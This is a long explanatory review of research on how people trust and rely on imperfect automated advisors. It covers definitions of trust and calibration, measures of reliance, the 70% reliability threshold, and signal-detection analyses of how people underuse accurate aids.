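# Trust in automation: how people rely on automated advisors that are sometimes wrong, and how accuracy and response time shape that reliance

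## What trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how they are measured

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people use advice from machines that are usually right but sometimes wrong. It is part of human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Since the 1980s, this research has spread from cockpits and control rooms to medical software and chatbots. An *aid*, or advisor, is an automated system that gives a person a diagnosis, warning, prediction or recommendation. The *operator* is the person who receives the advice and makes the decision.

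The automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives this accident as one of its opening examples of people relying on automation too much. It also describes some operators in paper mills who relied on automation too little, rejecting controllers that could have helped them. To describe these failures more precisely, we have to separate what people feel about an aid from what they do with it.

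### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another human. By this definition, trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the aid's advice, whatever the operator feels about it. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to ask operators about their trust or infer it.

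Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a ship's officer believes that the navigation system has been accurate, feels able to count on it, plans to steer by it, and then does so. Any step can fail to lead to the next. The officer may be too busy to consult the system, may have more confidence in a paper chart, or may find the system more trouble than it is worth. In Lee and See's words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

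A rival definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), causes a lot of confusion. They defined trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who says that the car's navigation system finds the best route at rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. This driver trusts the system under the attitude definition but not under the intention definition. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the intention as the result of weighing how trustworthy the system seems against what would be expected to happen without it. Two drivers with the same opinion of the system can then act differently because one knows the usual road better. The attitude definition is more useful for research on aids because it lets researchers measure the gap between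 opinion and action.

What does the attitude rest on? Lee and See name three grounds:

- *Performance* is what the aid does: its record so far, including its reliability, the share of cases in which it is right.
- *Process* is how the aid works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

An officer might trust a satellite navigation system because its positions have matched the landmarks for months (performance), because the officer understands how it computes a position (process), or because its makers designed it for the open sea (purpose). People also infer one basis for trust from another, for instance by assuming that a system with a good record uses a sound method. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be volatile when it has only one basis and steadier when it has several. This partly explains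 why operators sometimes abandon an aid after one error and sometimes keep relying on it after a series of errors.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in an aid and what the aid can actually do. An aid that is right 95% of the time deserves more trust than one that is right 60% of the time, so more trust is not always better. The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by Muir. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), Muir wanted designers to make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, give users explicit criteria for judging it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct whichever parts of their trust had gone wrong.

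*Overtrust* is trusting an aid more than its performance warrants, and *undertrust* (Lee and See write "distrust") is trusting it less than that. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the resulting behaviours misuse and disuse. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is often caused by false alarms. They also use the term *abuse* for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain in it. Abuse can lead operators to both misuse and disuse automation.

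Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly matched to particular aids, functions or moments, so Lee and See add two more properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes better aids from worse ones. If operators rate their trust in an aid with 60% reliability at 4.8 out of 7 and in one with 95% reliability at 5.0, their trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust matches the particular function and moment. If a crew judges its navigation system correctly in general but misjudges it on the one day it fails, the crew's trust lacks temporal specificity, and more information about the system's long-run record would not fix the problem.

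Trust is also hard to compare directly with reliability, because trust is rated on a scale and reliability is a percentage, and a rating of 5 out of 7 does not mean 71%. Researchers can check whether ratings rise and fall with reliability, which tests resolution. Or they can ask people to estimate how often the aid errs and compare the estimate with the actual error rate, which gives a proper calibration score. But that estimate is a belief, which comes one step before trust in the chain.

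### Three quantities called "response time"

The claim "response time affects trust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose time it is. Researchers use the phrase, or something close to it, for three quantities:

- *Aid delay*: the time the aid takes to give its advice.
- *Operator response time*: the time the person takes to decide or act.
- *Time pressure*: a limit on the time the person has for the decision.

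Aid delay is a property of the machine that an engineer can change, and time pressure is a property of the task. Operator response time is an outcome that researchers measure and try to explain.

A single experiment can involve aid delay, time pressure and operator response time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an advisor, which in one version was either a chatbot or another participant. The software created aid delay by holding back the chatbot's messages for a tenth of a second per character, so a typical message of 237 characters took about 24 seconds to arrive. A five-minute limit on each conversation created mild time pressure. The researchers also used operator response time to screen participants, excluding anyone who averaged under five seconds per question in the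 opening survey, which they took as a sign of inattention.

Results about one of these quantities do not carry over to another. Suppose a doctor is reading a scan and the aid takes ten seconds longer than usual. With no deadline, the doctor has ten extra seconds to look at the image and form an opinion before the advice arrives, which might well make the doctor less dependent on it. With a deadline of fifteen seconds, the same delay leaves at most five seconds to weigh the advice, and the doctor may simply accept it. The same delay could therefore reduce reliance in one case and increase it in the other. For the same reason, a finding that hurried people rely on an aid would be evidence about the effect of deadlines, not evidence that people trust fast aids.

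Operator response time is hard to interpret because a quick acceptance can come from well-founded confidence in the aid or from not reading the advice at all. It also depends on when timing starts. If the advice appears eight seconds after the scan and the doctor decides three seconds later, the response time is eleven seconds measured from the scan, which includes the aid's delay, or three seconds measured from the advice.

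People can also trust automation and intend to use it, but not rely on it because they do not have enough time to engage it, as Lee and See mention. An observer who saw only their behaviour would record disuse.

### Asking people, and counting what they do

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked participants how far they agreed with four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. Beltrão and colleagues use a longer questionnaire, with nine statements on a five-point scale. It covers the system's competence, its benevolence towards the user, the risk the user perceives, and the legal or technical safeguards around the system. The trust score is the average of the answers.

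Beltrão and colleagues also showed 938 people a short video about facial recognition for policing or for payments, then asked them to choose among seven phrases from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". They suggest that moderate to high trust is healthy and that complete trust may be a warning sign. Their suggestion is a sensible prompt for reflection, but the score cannot establish overtrust, because nobody in the surveys had used the system and the score does not measure how well it works.

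Behavioural measures avoid self-report. The most basic is the *agreement rate*, the share of a person's final decisions that match the aid's advice. Its weakness is that it also counts decisions the person would have made alone. Many experiments therefore have participants answer, see the advice, and answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines both the agreement rate and the *switch fraction*, which is the number of times a person changed their answer to match the advice, divided by the number of times their first answer differed from it.

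For numerical estimates the usual measure is *weight of advice*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. Suppose someone guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, the aid estimates 300, and the person settles on 260. The weight of advice is (260 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the advice. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

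A weight of 0.6 does not by itself show whether the person relied on the advice too much or too little. If the bridge is really 210 metres long, the advice increased the person's error from 10 metres to 50. Over many estimates, the best weight depends on who is more accurate. When both sources are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A person whose typical error is twice the aid's should give the advice a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so 0.6 is underuse. If the person and the aid are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and 0.6 is slightly too much.

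### Following good advice and following all advice

Agreement rates and switch fractions don't measure the quality of reliance either. Suppose two doctors, Ruth and Owen, each judge 100 scans as healthy or diseased, first alone and then with an aid's answer. The aid is right on 70 scans, and so is each doctor working alone. Each doctor's first answer matches the aid's on 60 scans, with both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right on each of these scans, and the aid is right on 20 and the doctor on 20.

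Ruth switches to the aid's answer on the 20 scans where the aid is right and keeps her own answer on the 20 where it is wrong. Owen also switches 20 times, but 10 times to a right answer and 10 times to a wrong one.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the aid | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Switches, out of all first disagreements | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Switches to right advice, out of all chances | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
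| Rejections of wrong advice, out of all chances | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Final answers that are correct | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

By agreement rate and by switch fraction the two doctors are identical. Ruth gains 20 correct answers from the aid and Owen gains none.

The third and fourth rows are the two rates that tell them apart, in the standard form given by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the person starts out wrong and the aid is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where the person starts out right and the aid is wrong. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the aid agree from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgement.

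Neither rate means much alone, because a doctor who always ignores the aid scores 100% for rejecting wrong advice and 0% for switching to right advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the danger. They asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was right on half of the 16 reviews shown. (Its usual accuracy was 86%; the researchers chose the reviews to include plenty of errors.) Without any explanation of the advice, participants switched to right advice 30% of the time and rejected wrong advice 72% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, not rejecting wrong advice meant switching to it, which participants did 28% of the time. They usually kept their own answers and barely distinguished right advice from wrong, so Schemmer and colleagues were too generous in reading the 72% as a sign that people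 could recognise wrong advice. When the program also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. That shows some discernment, though the rise in switching to right advice only just reached statistical significance.

The important quantity is the difference between those two switching rates. A measure called sensitivity captures the same idea but adjusts for a person's general tendency to say yes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an aid that was right on 75% of trials. From one version of the interface to another, the rate at which people followed right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed more advice of both kinds, but the overall share of trials with "appropriate" behaviour still rose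 from about 62% to 67%, because three quarters of the advice was right. Any change that makes people more willing to follow a fairly accurate aid will look like an improvement on that score, even if they learn nothing about when the aid is wrong.

Studies also differ in which cases they count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten score only final answers, ten use the two rates from Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a scheme based on whether the technology's influence was good or bad. The choice changes the results. If overreliance means ending up with the aid's wrong answer, Ruth overrelies on 10 of the 30 scans where the aid errs, because she and the aid made the same mistake from the start. The narrower count leaves out such cases, so by that count she never overrelies. Owen's figure is 67% on the first method and 50% on the second.

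The two rates can be measured only if people give a first answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this two-step procedure, but a smoke detector sounds without the householder first judging whether there is a fire. Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it, which would make them seem more independent than they are in ordinary use. Research on alarms uses different measures, such as *compliance*, which means acting as if there is a problem when the aid raises an alarm.

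### What makes reliance appropriate

Under a common definition, reliance is appropriate when people agree with the aid where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes this definition but remarks that the literature has not defined appropriate reliance well. The definition is fine as an ideal but can be unfair as a standard for judging people. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an aid that is right 99% of the time, working with a person who is right 50% of the time. If the aid's errors follow no pattern that the person could detect, the best policy is to accept its advice every time. The definition would still count this person as overrelying on the aid in one of every hundred decisions.

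The dispute depends on whether the errors are detectable. Systematic errors leave clues that random errors don't, and someone who learns those clues can do better than by accepting all the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a different standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person and the aid together outperform either one alone. Their participants did not meet it. A person who sensibly defers to the 99% aid also fails this standard, because they can only match the aid. For an aid with undetectable errors, a fairer test is whether the person does as well as the best available policy.

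### When attitude and behaviour diverge

In Lee and See's chain, people can distrust an aid and still follow it, and Jones and colleagues found many who did. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer every time. Afterwards, this group rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student and was sometimes right. The group adopted its answer 61% of the time, even though its record gave them reason to keep their own.

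The fifth question was the one each student had felt least sure about, which explains part of the result. In a later experiment, the final question was one the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence. Only 21% of participants then adopted the consistently wrong chatbot's answer, which was not reliably above chance. People who are unsure of their own answer can accept an aid's answer even when they have little confidence in the aid. The students also earned nothing for correct answers, so the stakes were small.

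Other recent work provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so self-reported reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), interviewed students described AI systems as error-prone and bad at mathematics, yet relied on them heavily because no human expert was available at two in the morning. Their reliance was self-reported rather than observed, but no trust questionnaire would pick up this reason for it. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the highlighted words raised the rate of switching to right advice by nine percentage points, while trust ratings barely changed, at 4.45 without them and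 4.40 with them.

Trust and reliance are moderately correlated (0.425), and noisy measurement probably lowers the figure, since each is measured with only a handful of survey items or decisions. A survey also asks for a general opinion, whereas each decision concerns one particular piece of advice. Jones and colleagues found that trust ratings mostly tracked behaviour. Where the two differed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to an advisor's failings, so people rated the advisor lower but kept following its advice. Asking operators whether they have noticed that an aid makes errors is therefore not enough to establish whether they will catch those errors.

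Measuring behaviour can go wrong too. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people how far they trusted an automated financial advisor and how much of an imaginary inheritance they would let it invest. A certificate or mathematical proof that the program respected their preferences made almost no difference to either. But a decision about imaginary money is closer to a stated intention than to reliance, and it may miss the pressures that lead people to act differently from how they say they would.

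### One measurement for two ideas

If trust and reliance can diverge, a study of calibrated trust should measure trust, but many do not. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts are distinct. Researchers typically vary how accurate the aid is and count how often people follow it, then report the count as evidence about trust in some papers and about reliance in others.

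The objection is sound. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier papers that define "appropriate trust" as following a model's prediction when it is correct and not following it when it is wrong, but this is a definition of appropriate reliance. Researchers who use it cannot identify people who follow an aid they distrust, because they would record those people as trusting it. When a paper reports that an intervention improved trust calibration, the first thing to check is whether the researchers asked participants what they thought of the aid.

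Benk and Sokol's second, broader objection is that calibration presupposes that someone knows the right answer. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. By every measure described so far, this is a success because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it, even though the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful where the options and the goal are settled in advance, as with a scan that either shows a tumour or does not. Much of what people now ask chatbots is not like that, and researchers who study such questions often make them measurable by supplying a fixed goal and an answer key that the real decision would lack.

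## How accurate an aid must be to help, and how much of its help people use

For questions with a known correct answer, such as whether a scan contains a tumour, researchers can work out how accurate an aid must be to help people. The usual figure is 70%, which Wickens and Dixon proposed in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007) and later papers repeat as a threshold. For example, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than no aid. The figure summarises the studies behind it reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular aid will help.

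### Where the 70% figure comes from

Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 20 studies that measured how well people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16 studies.) In each study, people could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon gave a comparison a score of 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. They gave 2 or −2 to a few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores rose with reliability and crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

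This scoring ignores the size of each benefit or cost, so a tiny improvement in a large study counts as 1 even though a big one in a small study may count as 0. Rein and colleagues redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They measured each effect in standard deviations of performance, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their fitted line crossed zero, where an aid neither helps nor hurts, at a reliability of 0.65. This was close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped.

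A bigger problem is that all nine negative effects in this second analysis came from two studies by the same research group. Both used simulated flying, and in both the aided task was not the person's main job. In the other ten studies the aids never made average performance worse, so without those two studies there is no crossover to estimate. An aid with 67% reliability improved performance by about three standard deviations in a visual search task, while one with 64% reliability lowered it by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations in simulated drone control, a difference too large for three percentage points of reliability to explain.

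So 70% is an average over the tasks that researchers happened to study. What matters for a given aid is how accurate the person would be without it, and how much attention the person can spare. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes a test of the first point. The same aid clearly improved detection by novices but made no measurable difference to certified screeners, who were already much better at the task. (The difference between the two groups' gains just missed statistical significance, at p = 0.06.)

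A heavy workload can make an imperfect aid either more or less helpful. A pilot with no time to look at the traffic display gains a lot from even a mediocre alarm, because otherwise the traffic would go unmonitored, but that pilot also has no time to check whether the alarm is right. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon compared this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver".

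In principle, though, a bad aid should not harm someone who can ignore it without effort. If people do worse with an aid than without it, either the aid is distracting them or they are giving its advice too much weight. To tell how much weight is too much, we need a way to calculate what the best possible user would do.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, provides that calculation. For example, an airport screener looks at X-ray images of bags and decides whether each one contains a knife. The *hit rate* (HR) is the share of bags with a knife that the screener flags. The *false-alarm rate* (FAR) is the share of bags without a knife that the screener flags.

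The theory assumes that each bag gives the screener a weaker or stronger impression that it contains a knife. Bags with knives give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds of bag overlap, because some knives are hard to see and some umbrellas look like knives. The screener flags a bag whenever the impression is stronger than some cutoff, called the *criterion*. Lowering the criterion catches more knives but also stops more harmless bags. A high hit rate alone therefore doesn't prove skill, since a screener who flags every bag has a hit rate of 100%.

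Skill is the distance between the two kinds of bag on the scale of impressions, measured in standard deviations. This is the *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. A screener with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A more nervous colleague might have a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. That is also a d′ of 1.68, so the colleague is no better at seeing knives and only flags more readily. A second formula captures the difference in readiness:

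c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The first screener has a c of 0, so they don't lean either way. The nervous one has a c of −0.64, and a negative c means leaning towards "yes". Both formulas assume the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, used this framework to calculate the most a person can gain from an aid that answers only yes or no. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, the best possible combination has a d′ of about 1.3. If neither favors yes or no and the two kinds of case are equally common, a person and an aid that are each right 69% of the time can together be right 74% of the time. The aid is well worth having even though its accuracy is just below the supposed 70% threshold.

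If the person's d′ is 1 and the aid's is only 0.5, the best combination reaches 1.08, which raises accuracy from 69% to about 70.5%. If the aid's d′ is 2, the combination reaches 2.06, and now it is the person who adds almost nothing, since the aid alone would be right 84% of the time and the pair manages 85%. Meyer and Kuchar give an approximate formula for the whole range:

best d′ ≈ √(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

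Combining a person with an aid can therefore help most when the two are about equally good. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the person and the aid make mistakes independently, when both may well miss a knife that lies at a strange angle.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose that half of all bags contain a knife, and that the screener working alone judges 80% of bags correctly, while the aid judges 93% correctly. Each is as accurate on bags with a knife as on bags without one, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 bags, both are right on 744, both are wrong on 14, only the aid is right on 186, and only the screener is right on 56. The screener's accuracy with the aid depends on how the screener handles the 242 bags on which they disagree.

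The crudest method is a *coin flip*. When the two answers differ, the screener picks one at random and gets half of these cases right, for a total of 744 + 121 = 865 correct answers.

Under *probability matching*, the screener follows the aid in 93% of disagreements because the aid is right 93% of the time. This is a mistake, although it sounds reasonable and people often do it in games of chance. The screener goes against the aid on about 17 bags, chosen at random, and is wrong on 13 of them, which brings the total judged correctly to 921.

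*Best decides* means that the more accurate partner always has the final word. Here that is the aid, so the total is 930.

To beat the aid, the screener has to override it selectively. In the *contingent criterion* strategy, which Robinson and Sorkin described in 1985, the screener does this by using a lower cutoff when the aid's answer is "knife" and a higher one when it is "no knife". How far the cutoff should move depends on the chance that the aid's answer is right (its predictive value), which in this example is 93% for both answers. The screener does best by overriding the aid only when their own look at the bag, taken alone, would make them more than 93% sure that the aid is wrong.

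*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 paper by Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley, sets out the calculation. If p is the chance of a knife given the aid's answer, the best cutoff is

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where d′ is the screener's own sensitivity and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives −2.59 / 1.68 = −1.54 after "knife" and +1.54 after "no knife". The hit and false-alarm rates of the pair are then weighted averages over the aid's two answers:

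HR = HRaid × HR(after "knife") + (1 − HRaid) × HR(after "no knife")

FAR = FARaid × FAR(after "knife") + (1 − FARaid) × FAR(after "no knife")

Substituting the numbers gives HR = 0.93 × 0.991 + 0.07 × 0.243 = 0.939 and a false-alarm rate of 0.061. The screener overrides the aid on about 25 bags in 1,000 and is right on 17 of them. This adds only nine correct answers to the 930 the screener could get by always copying the aid.

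A larger gain is possible if the aid reports how strong its evidence is. With *optimal weighting*, the screener averages the two strengths of evidence and weights each source by its sensitivity. The result is

d′ = √(d′operator² + d′aid²) = √(1.68² + 2.95²) = 3.40

which corresponds to 955 correct answers. Even a plain average with equal weights, called *uniform weighting*, gives 949.

| Strategy | What the screener does | Correct out of 1,000 | d′ |
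|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Decides alone | 800 | 1.68 |
| Coin flip | Picks either answer at random | 865 | 2.21 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 921 | 2.82 |
| Best decides | Always follows the aid | 930 | 2.95 |
| Contingent criterion, at its best | Overrides the aid only when more than 93% sure | 939 | 3.09 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the two strengths of evidence | 949 | 3.28 |
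| Optimal weighting | Averages them, weighted by sensitivity | 955 | 3.40 |

Screeners lose much more accuracy by ignoring this aid than by always following it. Compared with the best use of its yes/no advice, always following the aid results in nine fewer correct answers per thousand, while relying only on their own eyes results in 139 fewer.

### What people did with a 93% aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real people with these strategies. They asked students at an Australian university to imagine sorting samples of a mineral. Each sample was a square of random blue and orange dots, on average 52% one colour and 48% the other, and the student had to say which colour dominated. After practice, each student judged 100 squares alone and 100 with an aid. The researchers told the students the aid was right 93% of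 the time. Its answer appeared for one second before the square did, and after every trial the students were told whether they had been right.

The researchers ran the experiment three times, each time with usable data from about 36 participants. In the first version, the aid gave its answer with a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third was like the first but added a running score, with five points for a correct answer and minus five for an error. The researchers generated the aid's evidence at random from the true colour, so its errors were independent of the students' errors.

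The aid raised students' accuracy from about 84% to 90%, judging by their average hit and false-alarm rates. But the aid alone was right 93% of the time, so the average student would have done better by always copying its answers.

Across the three experiments, students fell short of optimal weighting by a full unit of d′ and of the best contingent criterion by 0.69. They did better than a coin flip and came closest to probability matching. Bartlett and McCarley tested all six strategies in the table, plus a rule of answering "orange" whenever either partner does, which also predicted better performance than the students achieved. Neither the numbers for strength of evidence nor the points made a detectable difference.

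Bartlett and McCarley found that the students' leanings shifted in the right direction after each of the aid's answers, but much less than probability matching predicts, so it would be wrong to conclude that the students were using that strategy. The average cutoff moved to −0.54 after "orange" and to 0.60 after "blue", while the ideal cutoffs were −1.19 and 1.19. Given the students' sensitivity of about 2, this means that they overrode the aid once their own evidence made them about 75% sure, when they should have waited until they were 93% sure.

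This account, in which people adjust their cutoff too little, fitted the data about as well as one in which each student copies the aid on a fixed share of trials and ignores it on the rest. The second account only worked if those shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across students, which Bartlett and McCarley thought implausible. Someone who adjusts a cutoff overrides the aid when the evidence looks strong, whereas someone who copies at random overrides it just as often when guessing. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared the accounts using easy and hard versions of a task with numerical readings. The best fit was a mixture in which people switch at random between the two strategies from trial to trial. If so, people waste an aid's advice in two ways, and correcting one may not correct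 the other.

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley repeated the test with a more realistic task than judging dots or invented minerals in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021). People viewed coloured X-ray images of baggage, some containing a knife, with an aid that was again right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied whether the advice came before or after the image, how certain people could be of what the target looked like, and how common knives were. Performance hardly changed between experiments. It was closest to the level expected from the coin-flip strategy, and so worse than with the dots.

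Studies of face matching found similar results. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from a simulated face-recognition system. They missed the system's errors and overruled many of its correct decisions. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five such experiments. Human checks on face-recognition systems are usually meant to catch mistakes, but in all five experiments people using the system did worse than the system alone, adding more mistakes than they removed. Their performance was closest to that of the least efficient strategies.

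### The better the aid, the more people waste

If people shift their cutoffs too little with every aid, they should waste more of the help from a more accurate one. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid did not. Yet people used the 60% aid with close to the best possible efficiency and the two better aids very inefficiently.

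This does not mean that people are skilled at using bad aids, because a bad aid offers almost no help to waste. For someone who is right 84% of the time alone, the best use of an aid that is right 60% of the time raises accuracy by about half a percentage point. A 96% aid could raise the same person's accuracy by more than 12 points. Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that the right strategy for a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who neglect every aid will use the right strategy for that one by accident.

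In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Andrade and colleagues varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Each of their 127 participants worked at one combination of difficulty and reliability, with and without the aid. People fell short of the ideal in every combination, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In both cases they had more reason to rely on the aid but failed to rely on it more. Difficulty matters because people should override an aid that is 93% accurate only when they are more than 93% sure of their own judgement, which should almost never happen on a hard task. Someone who overrides the aid as often on a hard task as on an easier one will therefore lose more correct answers.

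Studies of task difficulty often seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into near-circles and ellipses with an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The benefit of aid was evident on the difficult shapes. This is compatible with the findings of Andrade and colleagues, because a harder task leaves more room for help, so people can gain more from an aid even if they use a smaller share of what it offers.

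Evidence from a ship-steering study is harder to interpret. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer to avoid a collision while an automated aid advised them which way to turn. In the second experiment, students followed the advice 81% of the time on easy problems and 64% on hard ones. But the researchers had programmed the aid to err more often on harder problems, from never on easy ones to 41% of the time on the hardest, so some of the drop was justified. In the first experiment, the aid was right on 87.5% of turns, and students followed its correct turn advice only 72% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues hoped to bring that rate closer to the aid's reliability, but this target is too low for an aid that is much better than its user. In the baggage example, the screener who makes the best use of the 93% aid agrees with it on 97.5% of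 bags.

Older research suggests that this is part of a general habit. People who detect signals without an aid also adjust their cutoffs too little when signals become more common or errors more serious, which psychologists call "sluggish beta" (beta is another measure of the criterion). Meyer and Kuchar review studies of aided decisions and find the same thing. They also find that an aid influences people even when its output is unrelated to the truth. So people tend to give some weight to any aid and too little extra weight to a good one. This could explain why they give a poor aid too much weight, which contributes to the losses below the crossover, and a good aid far too little.

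### Bad reasoning or a saving of effort?

People might have good reasons for using an aid inefficiently. To weight its advice optimally, they must know how reliable their own impressions and the aid's are, know what its numbers mean, and compute a weighted average on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that their students ignored the numbers to save effort. The students earned a flat ten Australian dollars, and the points in the third experiment had no value outside it. In the baggage example, people who ignore the strength of the aid's evidence lose at most 16 correct answers in 1,000, and the effort they save could be worth that loss.

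An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe supports this view of graded advice. Student pilots had to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. Each pilot used a simple alarm in one session and, in another, a three-level alarm that included a middle level for borderline cases. Pilots responded to conflicts faster with the three-level alarm than with the simple one when the cursor was easy to control, but slower with it when the cursor was hard to control and they had less attention to spare for the extra information.

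But a wish to save effort does not explain most of the loss. Copying the 93% aid would have taken the students less effort than what they did, and it would have raised their accuracy from 90% to 93%. They could also have used the graded advice with little effort, for instance by following the aid when its number was high and relying on their own judgment when it was low. Bartlett found no improvement when she replaced the numbers with confidence ratings, odds or words. Meyer and Kuchar also describe an experiment in which making the task more laborious did not change how strongly people responded to the aid, although people who wanted to save effort should have relied on it more.

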